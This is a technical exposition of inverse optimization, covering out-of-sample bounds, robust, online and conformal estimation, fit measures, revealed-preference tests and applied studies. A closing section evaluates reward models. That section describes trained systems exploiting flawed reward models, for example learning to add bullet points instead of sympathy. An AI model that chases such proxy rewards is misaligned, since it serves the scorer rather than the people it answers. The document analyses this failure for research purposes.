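An estimate can be wrong about what a person wants and still predict what they will do, as θ1 = 0.75 does in the hidden-limit example. Most guarantees in inverse optimization are about prediction. They limit how badly an estimate can do *out of sample*, meaning on decisions the observer hasn't seen yet.

Some theorems require the person's true objective to belong to the family that the observer searches. Most also require the records to be independent draws from one distribution of situations, and future situations to come from the same distribution.

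### From the observed loss to the expected loss

Suppose an observer fits weights to N evenings and finds an average loss of 0.1. If the observer had fixed the weights beforehand, the average loss over N independent evenings would typically differ from the expected loss by an amount proportional to 1/√N. But the observer chose the weights to fit these evenings, so 0.1 is probably lower than the expected loss. A guarantee therefore has to hold for all candidate weights at once, which makes the constant in front of 1/√N larger for more flexible families of candidates.

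Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis prove a bound of this kind in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*. With high probability, the expected first-order loss of the fitted objective exceeds the observed average by at most a constant divided by √N, so a hundred times more data reduces this limit by a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues state the result for conic forward problems, a broad class of convex problems that includes linear programs. If the forward problem is linear, the bound also applies to the suboptimality loss.

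The family can be very flexible. Bertsimas and colleagues use a *kernel* method, which builds functions from a measure of similarity between decisions and gives each function a norm that grows with its roughness. They choose the smoothest function that nearly explains the data. The family may have infinitely many dimensions, but they prove that this function needs only one term per record, so a convex program can find it. Limiting the norm also limits the constant in the bound. In their traffic application, the unknown function is a single curve that relates the delay on any road to how full the road is.

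### The best member of a wrong family

This argument doesn't use the person's true objective, so the bound holds even if the family of objectives doesn't include it.

The person in the earlier example likes a balanced evening and maximizes x1·x2. On half of the evenings, travel doubles the time each hour of the first activity takes. The person chooses (2,2) on ordinary evenings and (1,2) on slow ones. No linear objective explains both choices, because the first requires θ1 = 0.5 and the second requires θ1 = 0.667. The expected suboptimality loss is lowest at θ1 = 0.5, where it equals 0.125. With enough data, the estimate settles at that value of θ1 and the observed loss settles at 0.125, as the theory predicts.

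But the person made no mistake and lost nothing. The 0.125 is a loss only if the options are valued with equal weights. An assistant that follows the estimate on a slow evening picks (0.5,3), which is worth 1.5 to the person, instead of (1,2), which is worth 2.

When a family doesn't contain the true objective, its best member depends on how often each situation comes up as well as on the person's tastes. If 60% of evenings were slow instead of half, the best linear weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.667, even though the person's tastes hadn't changed. If the family contained the true objective, the true weights would minimize the expected loss for any mix of situations.

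In reward learning, these conditions hold when developers test a reward model on held-out comparisons drawn at random from the same prompts, outputs and annotators as the training data. For a large neural network, though, the constant may be too big for the bound to be of much use. The bound stops applying once developers train a system to score highly on the reward model, because the system's outputs no longer come from the same distribution as the training data.

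### A certificate from the worst case

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a more cautious method, *distributionally robust* inverse optimization. The observer assumes that the records only roughly represent the person's behaviour and looks for weights that do well under every distribution close to that of the records.

"Close" here refers to the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into another. Suppose half of the records are (3, 1) and half are (2.8, 1). Turning this into a distribution with only (3, 1) means moving half of the probability by 0.2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

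The observer forms a distribution by giving each record equal probability. The *Wasserstein ball* is the set of all distributions over feasible decisions and the conditions they arise in that are within a distance ε of this one. For each candidate θ, the observer computes the highest expected loss over the ball, then picks the θ with the lowest worst-case loss. That loss is the *certificate*.

The certificate is the highest expected loss over all distributions in the ball, so the true expected loss can't exceed it if the ball contains the true distribution of the person's decisions. If the ball contains that distribution with probability at least 1 − β, the certificate holds with at least the same probability. The argument works for any loss, and for summaries of the loss other than its average, such as the mean of the worst tenth of losses.

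If the only record is (3,1), every θ1 from 0.5 to 1 fits it perfectly under the suboptimality loss. With ε = 0.1, the worst case shifts the decision by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the weights, which adds 0.1 times the length of the weight vector to the loss. Among weights that sum to one, equal weights give the shortest vector, so the method returns θ1 = 0.5 with a certificate of about 0.071. If the person's true weight is 0.9, the certificate is still correct because the estimate's actual loss on (3,1) is zero, but guarding against shifts in the records doesn't bring the estimate any closer to what the person wants.

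### How large the ball has to be

The required radius has two parts:

ε = ε0 + εN(β).

The first part covers errors in the records. The observer has to know a bound ε0 on the distance between the distributions of the noisy records and the clean decisions. For example, if the log is never off by more than 0.2 hours, ε0 = 0.2 is enough. More data doesn't reduce this part.

The second part covers sampling error. In the simplest version, if each record contains k > 2 numbers (the conditions and the decision together) and N is large enough,

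εN(β) = [log(c1/β) / (c2·N)]^(1/k).

Halving the sampling error therefore takes 2^k times as much data, where k is the number of values in each record. That is 16 times as much with two conditions and two activities, and about a million times as much with 20 values per record. The larger experiments have 100 values per record, and no realistic amount of data would be enough for them.

The constants c1 and c2 also depend on features of the distribution that the observer doesn't know. In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation. They fit the weights to part of the data using radii between 0.0001 and 0.5, then choose the radius whose weights best predict the rest. This is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover a radius chosen this way, so their experiments provide evidence that the method predicts well but don't demonstrate the guarantee.

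For linear objectives, a convex program finds the exact answer. For quadratic objectives, just evaluating the worst case is NP-hard, even with a single record. A convex upper bound can be used instead, which keeps the certificate valid but may make it looser. If the observer wants to predict the decision itself, a certificate J for the suboptimality loss gives a certificate of (2/γ)·J for the distance loss, where γ is again the curvature of the objective. For linear objectives, γ is zero, so the certificate doesn't limit the distance.

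None of this requires the true objective to be in the family. If the records have no errors and the radius shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the estimates approach weights that minimize the expected loss within the family. For the person who likes balanced evenings, the estimate of θ1 again approaches 0.5.

### What robustness gained in experiments

In the linear experiments, simulated people chose at random among decisions whose value was within 1 of the best. The observer had to predict the best decisions from only ten records. With 50 decision variables and 50 conditions, the robust method had an expected suboptimality loss of 0.54, compared with 0.62 for the first-order method, and both had a distance loss of 1.4. With ten variables and ten conditions, the suboptimality loss was 0.12 for the robust method and 0.14 for the first-order method, and the distance losses were 0.56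 and 0.61.

The researchers also tried minimizing the distance loss directly. The solver found no feasible solution within their limit of 2,000 iterations when there were more than ten records. It found solutions with fewer records, but the robust method still predicted better, even when measured by the distance loss. They conclude that robustness may matter more than using the right loss.

A second set of experiments simulated consumers buying ten products, and fitted a quadratic utility. Each cell gives the suboptimality loss and then the distance loss on new data:

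| Source of error | First-order | Suboptimality | Robust suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers choose imperfectly | 0.32; 1.3 | 0.086; 0.47 | 0.079; 0.39 |
| Records off by up to 0.1, often infeasible | 0.092; 0.63 | unbounded | 0.040; 0.24 |
| True utility is a sum of square roots | 0.83; 2.8 | 0.62; 2.4 | 0.60; 2.2 |

Robustness helps most with infeasible records, where the plain suboptimality method breaks down. It helps least when the family is wrong, reducing the two losses by about 3% and 8%. This makes sense, because robustness prevents overfitting to a small sample but can't supply an objective that the family lacks. The distance loss in the last row is also by far the highest, even though those consumers chose perfectly and the observer recorded their choices exactly. (The utility functions differ between rows, so this comparison is only rough.)

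The method suits a robot that learns from demonstrations involving a few joint angles, measured by sensors with a known maximum error. It is much harder to apply to language-model outputs, because they have far too many dimensions and developers don't know a comparable bound on annotators' mistakes.

### Faster learning from perfect data

The error can shrink much faster if the data are perfect. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of d known features, that the person always picks the unique best option, and that the observer records it exactly. The observer picks weights consistent with all T records, using a convex criterion that gives a unique answer. A *mismatch* occurs if, in a new situation, the person's choice isn't among the best options under the estimate. With probability at least 1 − β over the training data,

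probability of a mismatch ≤ (2/T)·(d + log(1/β)),

as long as T is more than 2(d + log(1/β)). For d = 10, T = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.002 × (10 + 3.0), or about 2.6%. This is a simplified version of a binomial formula that gives about 1.6%. Ten times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller, whereas a gap proportional to 1/√N would shrink only by a factor of about three.

The proof treats each record as a random constraint on the weights, an approach called scenario optimization that Campi and Garatti analysed in 2008. In a convex program with d unknowns, at most d constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. If one of T + 1 records is set aside at random, the estimate from the other T can fail on that record only if that record is one of the d or fewer that determine the solution for the full set. The chance of this is at most d/(T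 + 1), or about 1% in the example. This bounds the average chance of failure over all possible datasets, and the term log(1/β) allows for unlucky ones.

### When a low mismatch isn't enough

A mismatch of zero doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the two-dial example from Fatemi and colleagues shows. The dials, a1 and a2, each run from −1 to 1. The person's value is a1 − a2 in one kind of situation and a1 + a2 in the other, and each kind occurs half the time.

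If the weights place value only on the first dial, every setting of the second dial ties for best, so the mismatch probability is zero. But the right setting of the second dial is worth 2 to the person, a random one is worth 1 on average, and the opposite extreme is worth 0.

The incenter's margin requirement solves this problem. Weights that count only the first dial fail the requirement because moving the second dial changes the option without changing its value. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the incenter estimate has a single best option that matches the person's choice in all but a fraction ε of new situations. The bound ε, the number of records and the confidence are the same as before. The proof requires the consistent set to have some width in every direction, which is always true if there are finitely many options and the best one is unique.

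Even the incenter estimate needn't recover the true objective. In the dial example, the true objective gives the second dial a weight of −1 in the first situation and 1 in the second. Another objective gives the first dial a weight of 2, and gives the second dial a weight of −2 in the first situation and 4 in the second. It also passes the margin test and chooses correctly in both situations. But in a new situation 40% of the way from the first to the second, the second dial's weight is −0.2 under the true objective, which turns the dial down, and 0.4 under the other objective, which turns it up. The guarantee covers only situations from the distribution that produced the data.

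No other method can do much better under the same assumptions. Fatemi and colleagues show that for any learning algorithm, there is a person and a distribution of situations for which the algorithm needs on the order of (d + log(1/β))/ε records to keep the mismatch below ε with confidence 1 − β. They also construct a single case that is equally hard for a class of estimators. They have to restrict the class because an estimator defined as picking the weights closest to the true ones would be right immediately.

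These conditions hold when the demonstrator is a program, such as a planner that exactly optimizes a weighted sum of known features. They rarely hold for human judgements. If one annotator prefers answer A and another prefers B, only equal scores are consistent with both preferences, and the incenter doesn't exist.

### Weights that improve on the person

Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, gets a similar rate from imperfect decisions by requiring the weights to produce a unique best decision that is at least as good as the person's in every component, rather than to explain what the person did. The probability that the weights fail to do this in a new situation is of order d/N, up to logarithmic factors.

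In the earlier example, a person's best choice is (3,1), but lapses lead them to choose (3,0) and (2.5,1). No weights explain both lapses, but (3,1) is at least as good as either in both activities, so any θ1 strictly between 0.5 and 1 meets Kitaoka's condition. In tests on synthetic and real data, replacing the suboptimality loss with a loss designed for this purpose improved the results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

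The person no longer has to choose perfectly, but the family still has to contain weights that always improve on the person's choices. The observer also has to know that more of each component is better. The method can't handle someone who occasionally picks (1,3) by mistake, because no feasible decision improves on (1,3) in both activities.

A driving assistant could use this approach if everyone agrees that arriving sooner and using less fuel are both improvements. There is usually no such list of agreed components for comparing answers.

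### Learning one decision at a time

*Online* inverse optimization doesn't require independent data. In each round, the observer estimates the weights, uses the estimate to recommend an option from a new set, and compares the recommendation with the person's choice. The options can change in any way from round to round, even if an adversary chooses them. The *regret* is the total value, measured with the true weights, that the person would have lost by following the recommendations.

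In 2017, Bärmann and colleagues introduced a simple method that moves the weights towards the person's choice after each round. Suppose the current estimate is (0.3, 0.7), so the observer recommends (1, 3), but the person chooses (3, 1). The choice minus the recommendation is (2, −2), and adding a tenth of this to the weights gives (0.5, 0.5). The method's total regret grows at most in proportion to √T.

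Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reduce the total regret over T rounds to order d log T, where d is the number of weights, so the average regret per round falls roughly as (d log T)/T. Gollapudi and colleagues achieved the same rate in 2021, but their method must track a constraint for every past round. Sakaue and colleagues use the *online Newton step*, which adjusts the size of each correction according to the directions of earlier ones, so the computation per round doesn't grow with T.

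Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose each of the first d rounds involves an activity that the observer knows nothing about, and a coin flip has determined whether the person likes it. Any guess is wrong half the time, so the regret is at least proportional to d.

Fatemi and colleagues show that independent situations don't necessarily make the problem easier, because expected regret can still grow in proportion to d log T for the restricted class of estimators in their lower bound. When the decisions are integers, *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gives stronger guarantees of constant regret and a finite number of mistakes.

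### When the person chooses badly

Sakaue and colleagues also allow for imperfect decisions. Let ΔT be the total value that the person gives up through lapses over T rounds. Up to constants, the regret is then at most

d·log T + √(ΔT·d·log T).

If someone loses 0.1 in every round, ΔT is 0.1·T. The regret then grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average regret per round still goes to zero, whereas a bound proportional to ΔT would allow it to stay constant. To get the better rate, the observer runs about log T copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates and combines their estimates, without needing to know ΔT in advance.

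However, this regret compares the recommendations with what the person actually did instead of with the best options. Sakaue and colleagues explain that no better guarantee is possible in general. If the person chooses (0,0) every evening regardless of their weights, the observer learns nothing about those weights. So if the person's choices are nearly optimal, the recommendations will eventually be too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an assistant will correct the person's lapses.

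The guarantee assumes that the true weights belong to the set the observer searches, but its proof works for any weights in that set. The bound is therefore still meaningful when the true objective lies outside the set. For the person who likes balanced evenings, we can use θ1 = 0.5 as a stand-in, with an average lapse of 0.125 per evening. The bound then holds, but it applies to regret measured with equal weights rather than with the person's own objective.

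If the data are independent, the observer can average the estimates from all rounds and use the result for future decisions. Its expected suboptimality loss exceeds that of the true weights by at most order

(d·log T)/T + √(Δ·d·log T / T),

where Δ is the largest lapse in any round. For a person who never errs, this is nearly as fast as the noiseless rate. With lapses, it goes back to roughly 1/√T.

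The online setting resembles reward learning in which developers collect new comparisons after each update to a system. The system's outputs keep changing, so the comparisons are not independent draws from one distribution, but the online bounds don't require them to be. The bounds do require a reward that is linear in fixed features and one set of weights for all annotators. They cover only the rounds in which someone provides feedback, so they don't apply after developers stop collecting comparisons and deploy the system.

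### Conformal inverse optimization

An estimate can fit every decision perfectly and still give terrible recommendations. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) constructs a case in which people can meet a requirement with one unit of B, many units of A (say 21), or a mixture. A and B cost the same per unit, so B is much the better choice, but each person perceives the costs differently. If the perceived cost vectors are spread evenly over all directions, about 97% of people choose B and 3% choose A.

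The suboptimality loss leads to weights under which 21 units of A cost exactly as much as one unit of B. These weights make everyone's choice optimal, because A and B tie. But so do all the mixtures, and a mixture picked at random costs 11 times as much as B on average. Replacing 21 with a larger number makes this excess cost as large as one likes. Lin and colleagues show that the distributionally robust method doesn't help, because the same weights are still optimal for it.

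Their solution is to learn a set of weights in three steps:

1. Split the records into a training part and a validation part.
2. Estimate the weights from the training part, with any loss.
3. Use the validation part to choose an angle, and include all weights within that angle of the estimate.

For each validation decision, the observer finds the angle the estimate would have to turn before that decision became optimal. With 99 validation decisions and a target of 90%, the observer uses the 90th smallest of these angles. A recommender then picks the option with the best worst case over all weights within that angle of the estimate. In the example, this is B, which never costs more than 1 under weights of length one, whereas a small increase in the weight on A makes 21 units of A very expensive.

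The coverage guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the set contains some weights that make the next person's decision optimal. The next person comes from the same population as those in the validation part, so the angle for their decision is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The guarantee holds even if the initial estimate is poor. But each decision has to be exactly optimal under some weights in the family, which rules out a record like (2.8,1.0) that no amount of turning the weights would make optimal.

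Requiring a set to explain the next decision is much weaker than requiring it to contain the true weights. If a tenth of the log's entries have the two activities swapped, θ1 = 0.5 alone covers every record, even though the person's true weight is 0.9. With the hidden limit, any set that contains a θ1 between 0.5 and 1 covers the choice of (3,1), but it may well leave out the true value of 0.3.

To guarantee good recommendations, Lin and colleagues must therefore also assume that the average of people's impressions lies within some distance σ of the truth. They can then bound how far the recommendations fall short of the best option, judged both by the true costs and by people's impressions of them. If everyone shares the same misconception, σ is large and the bound on the true shortfall is weak.

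In reward learning, the method suits a system that has to satisfy the next annotator from a stable pool whose members weigh the same known features differently. The set then reflects how much their opinions vary, and a cautious system would choose outputs that do reasonably well across all of them. But the coverage guarantee still holds if most of the pool prefers confident answers even when they are wrong, because weights that reward confidence explain the next annotator's judgement very well.

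## Detecting a wrong model

Many of these guarantees hold even when the model is wrong, so the observer can't use them to detect that it is wrong. The obvious sign is the *residual*, the misfit that remains under the best-fitting weights.

### What a residual reveals

A large residual shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. The cause may be noise, lapses, a wrong family of objectives or, as Chan and colleagues point out in their survey, circumstances that the observer can't see.

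Where the misfit occurs can help narrow down its cause. For example, the person who likes balanced evenings chooses (2,2) on ordinary evenings and (1,2) on slow ones, when each hour of the first activity uses up two hours. With θ1 = 0.5, the suboptimality loss is zero on ordinary evenings and 0.25 on slow ones. Random recording errors are an unlikely cause, because they would probably affect both kinds of evening. At least two explanations remain: the person may like balance, or may value all hours equally but have to leave the second activity after two hours on slow evenings. Both fit every choice perfectly, but they predict different choices if the second activity stayed open longer.

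The misfit may also come from treating several people as one. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, give an example where everyone wants to minimize two quantities, but people differ in which one they care about more. Their choices lie along two edges of a triangle. An observer who treats the differences as noise averages the choices, which gives a point inside the triangle, and then moves to the nearest point on the boundary. That point is on the third edge and is optimal only for someone who wants to maximize both quantities.

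A small residual is not conclusive either. In the hidden-limit example, the residual was zero, but the inferred preference was the opposite of the person's real one. A flexible enough model can fit almost any record, so the observer also needs to know how badly the model could have fit a different record.

### A measure of fit modelled on R²

Chan, Lee and Terekhov put the residual on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call the *coefficient of complementarity*:

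ρ = 1 − (error under the best-fitting weights) / (average error under m reference weights).

Each of the m constraints has one set of reference weights, which points in the direction of that constraint's coefficient vector. If the weights are unrestricted, one of these sets always fits a single record best, so their average fit shows how well the observer would do by picking one at random.

The measure is analogous to R² in linear regression, which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect fit, and adding a free coefficient to the model never lowers them.

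For the record (2.8, 1.0) in the running example, the errors are:

| Constraint | Reference weights | Suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| x1 ≤ 3 | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| x2 ≤ 3 | (0, 1) | 2.0 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | (−1, 0) | 2.8 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | (0, −1) | 1.0 |

The average is 1.22, so ρ = 1 − 0.1/1.22 ≈ 0.92. An observer who knows that the person enjoys both activities should leave out the last two rows, which lowers ρ to 0.87. The full calculation gives 0.62 for the record (2,1), which is further from any limit.

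If the person's true weight is 0.7, the true weights have a loss of 0.14 and score only 0.89. The estimate scores higher because the observer chose it to minimize the same error that ρ measures. So ρ can help compare models but can't show that an estimate is true. Chan, Lee and Terekhov say that no universal threshold separates good fits from bad ones. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) extends the measure from one observed decision to many.

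Chan, Lee and Terekhov tested ρ on a production-planning problem in which they knew the true costs. They computed the cheapest plan for a year of demand data, perturbed it slightly, and then tried to recover the hourly costs from the result. Each successive model relaxed the restrictions that a manager might place on the costs:

| Model | Regular time | Overtime | Idle time | Inventory | Backorders | ρ |
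|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 14 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 17 | |
| 1 (strictest) | 6 | 21 | 24 | 2 | 25 | 0.426 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 0.0035 | 2 | 6 | 0.846 |
| 3 | 12 | 21 | 1.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 0.906 |
| 4 (no restrictions) | 42 | 21 | 21 | 209,895 | 21 | 0.999 |

As the fit improved over the first three models, the total error in the estimated costs fell from 34 to 29 to 15. The last model fits almost perfectly but puts the cost of inventory more than 50,000 times too high. The observed plan held no inventory, so the method could put nearly all the weight on a cost that the plan never incurred. This left very little weight on the costs the plan did incur, so the measured error in fit nearly vanished.

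### Tests of consistency in economics

Economists can check whether any reasonable objective could explain a set of choices, without first picking a family such as linear objectives. The data are the bundles of goods a consumer bought at various known prices. A consumer who bought one bundle when another cost no more has *revealed a preference* for the first. The choices are inconsistent if a chain of such preferences leads from a bundle back to itself and at least one rejected bundle in the chain was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead.

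The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices is free of such cycles exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every choice optimal. Equivalently, there are numbers ut and λt > 0 for each observation t such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

us ≤ ut + λt · pt·(xs − xt),

where pt is the vector of prices and xt the bundle bought. Here ut is the utility of the bundle and λt is the value of an extra unit of money, much like a price in the dual problem. The conditions are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can check them.

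We can apply this test to the person who likes balanced evenings if we treat hours as money and ignore the three-hour caps. On an ordinary evening, (1,2) would have taken only three hours, so choosing (2,2) reveals a preference for it over (1,2). On a slow evening, (2,2) would have taken six hours, so choosing (1,2) doesn't reveal a preference between the two. The choices form no cycle, so the linear model's misfit doesn't have to come from inconsistent behaviour, and a different objective could remove it.

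Real choices often contain some cycles, and Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how serious they are. Suppose a person has a budget of four hours each evening. On one evening, each hour of the first activity uses two hours of the budget, and they choose (1.5, 1). On another, each hour of the second activity uses two, and they choose (1, 1.5). Each choice uses all four hours, but the other would have used only 3.5, so the two choices contradict each other. To compute the index, the observer counts an option as rejected only if it would have used less than a fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears, which here is 3.5/4, or 0.875, as if the person had wasted an eighth of their time. The index resembles the smallest tolerance δ that explains all the records, but it measures lapses in hours or money instead of in value.

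Passing the test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets. In the two-evening example, a contradiction requires more than 4/3 hours of the first activity on the evening when it is slow, and more than 4/3 hours of the second on the other evening. If every point on each budget line is equally likely, each of these has a probability of 1/3, so both happen 1/9 of the time and 89% of random choosers would pass. If the evenings had differed only in length, anyone who used all the available time would have passed. The test becomes more demanding when the observer adds evenings that differ in the time one activity takes relative to the other.

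### What applied studies have checked

Fit and consistency are both calculated from the data the observer used to infer the objective. A stronger test compares the inferred objective with something outside those data, and the applied studies differ in what they compare it with.

Radiotherapy planners have to trade off the dose to a tumour against the dose to nearby organs, and they often set the weights by trial and error. According to Chan, Lee and Terekhov, a 2014 study by Chan and colleagues showed that inverse optimization could infer suitable weights from approved plans for prostate cancer. Researchers later used such weights to train models that predict weights for new patients from their anatomy.

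Chan, Lee and Terekhov took one approved plan and tested which of 18 possible objectives were needed to reproduce it. With only two, which penalized high doses to the bladder and rectum, ρ was 0.724. Adding the maximum doses to the tops of the two thigh bones raised it to 0.737, and then adding the mean doses to the bladder and rectum raised it to 0.947. All 18 objectives gave 0.948. They also solved the forward problem with the inferred weights and compared how much of each organ received each dose. The plan from six objectives was closer to the approved plan than the one from two, which suggests that ρ measures a kind of similarity that clinicians care about. But the weights were inferred from that same approved plan, so the comparison didn't test prediction and couldn't show whether the planner had those priorities.

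Chan, Eberg and colleagues (2019), in *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance*, used patient survival as an outside check. They wanted to score how closely the care of patients with stage III colon cancer in Ontario followed the recommended sequence of tests and treatments. Their method assigns each step a cost so that the recommended sequences are as close as possible to the lowest-cost routes through a network of medical activities. Many sets of costs do this equally well, so the researchers used data on 763 patients diagnosed in 2010 and picked the set that best separated the 257 who had died from the survivors.

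They then scored 4,242 patients diagnosed between 2012 and 2016, of whom 880 died. After adjustment for age, cancer stage, other illnesses and several more factors, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with a 20% lower risk of death at any given time (hazard ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.84). Three standard measures, which count the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, had weaker associations with survival, with intervals ranging from 0.80–0.87 to 0.83–0.90.

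The researchers also repeated the analysis but swapped the survivors and the patients who died when choosing the costs. The new costs fitted the recommended sequences just as well, so this fit alone could not be used to distinguish the two sets of costs. With the new costs, however, a higher score was associated with a 15% *higher* risk of death.

This study tested whether the score is useful on patients whose data weren't used to choose the costs. It doesn't show that following the sequence caused the better survival, since healthier patients may find it easier to complete chemotherapy. However, the researchers found that their results were not very sensitive to unmeasured factors. The costs are a way of scoring care, not anyone's preferences, so there were no true costs to recover. *Inverse Optimization on Hierarchical Networks* (2021) applied a similar method to breast cancer in Ontario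 and found a significant association with survival in every patient subgroup.

Delivery routes provide the clearest test of prediction. For a 2021 competition, Amazon released 6,112 routes driven by experienced drivers in five American metropolitan areas, and used another 3,072 to test how well models could reproduce drivers' routes. Scores were based on the order of stops and the travel times between them, and lower scores meant closer matches. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) later used these data to infer how reluctant drivers are to travel between zones of a city. A general method scored 0.0535, which would have ranked 11th against the 48 finalists. A version tailored to the problem would have ranked second, with a score of 0.0302. With a fifth of the training data, the tailored version still scored 0.0334.

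Much of the improvement came from patterns in Amazon's zone codes, which competitors had also noticed. Drivers tended to finish one group of related codes before starting the next, so the researchers added penalties for breaking this pattern. The penalties improve prediction whether drivers prefer that order or follow it because the company planned deliveries that way. The reason would matter if Amazon wanted to know which routes drivers would choose for themselves.

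Nobody can observe the drivers' true weights, but Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the weights were known. A program planned routes for up to 15 vehicles and 200 customers, using real driving times as its costs. The researchers measured the error in the inferred weights (truth), the difference between the predicted and actual routes (prediction), and the extra driving time that the inferred weights would add (usefulness). The new algorithm did better than two earlier ones on all three. However, the simulated planner minimized a cost function of exactly the assumed form, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

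### Checks on reward models

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out preferences, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Like a residual, this is hard to interpret by itself, because low accuracy may reflect disagreement among annotators instead of a bad model. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, a model that gives each answer a single score can match at most 70% of their judgements.

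A version of the economists' consistency test can also be applied to annotators' preferences. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can explain all three judgements. But many datasets contain only two answers to each prompt, so no such cycle can arise and every annotator passes. With three answers and a judgement on every pair, someone answering at random still passes 75% of the time. With five answers, the figure falls to 12%. Even a demanding version of the test would show only that annotators' judgements are consistent, which doesn't make them correct.

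Benchmarks try to test reward models more accurately by using comparisons in which one answer is demonstrably better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and not previously released. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on benchmarks with two answers. One part uses questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. There, a good reward model should prefer every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

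Malik and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks.

The benchmark was a much poorer guide when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Some of the worst reward models did have low scores, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had a different base model from the language model being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in other benchmarks. They recommend copying the recipe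 of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that a system's outputs during training may differ greatly from the answers in a benchmark. Best-of-N sampling avoids part of this problem because the language model that writes the answers doesn't change.

Another possible reason is that a reward model can pick the right answer on the wrong grounds. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers trained the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

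To find out why, Lai and colleagues compared the reward models' reasoning with reference explanations. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A system trained on such a reward can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On one benchmark, the reasoning behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

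Across the reward models the researchers tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained system's performance. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reasoning also matched a reference explanation, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is encouraging, but the study compared only a handful of reward models, and the researchers had trained some of them to do well on the stricter measure. On the benchmark where they plotted the results, ordinary accuracy ranged only from about 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them.

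Training for accuracy alone can make a model's reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with mismatched reasoning rose from 40% to 47%. Also rewarding it for matching the reference reasoning raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29%. The language model trained with this second version averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 when trained with the accuracy-only version and 53.9 before training.

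*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can account for differences between users. It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with the performance of systems that use the reward models, both for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning.

These studies mainly measure usefulness, using further benchmarks. A benchmark can check answers in mathematics or code directly, but in open-ended conversation another language model often acts as the judge and scores the answers. If the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to confident or neatly formatted answers, the trained system's score can rise without its answers getting closer to what people want.

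## Sequential decisions and wrong models of the environment

In sequential problems, an observer who is wrong about the environment can also be wrong about what the person wants, as with the driver who avoided the unreliable bridge. The easiest way to see how is to write the MDP as a linear program, like the one for the four-hour evening.

### The MDP as a linear program

The variables of this program are frequencies. The *occupancy measure* d(s,a) is how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less:

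d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · (probability of being in s and taking a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes all the frequencies sum to one. The forward problem is then:

maximize Σ r(s,a)·d(s,a)
subject to Σ d(s,a) − γ · Σ p(s|s′,a′)·d(s′,a′) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) for every state s, and all d(s,a) ≥ 0.

In each constraint, the first sum runs over the actions available in s, the second runs over all pairs of states and actions, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These *flow constraints* require the time a policy spends in a state to match its arrivals there, either at the start or from other states. Every policy satisfies them, and every solution corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the sum of d over the actions available in s.

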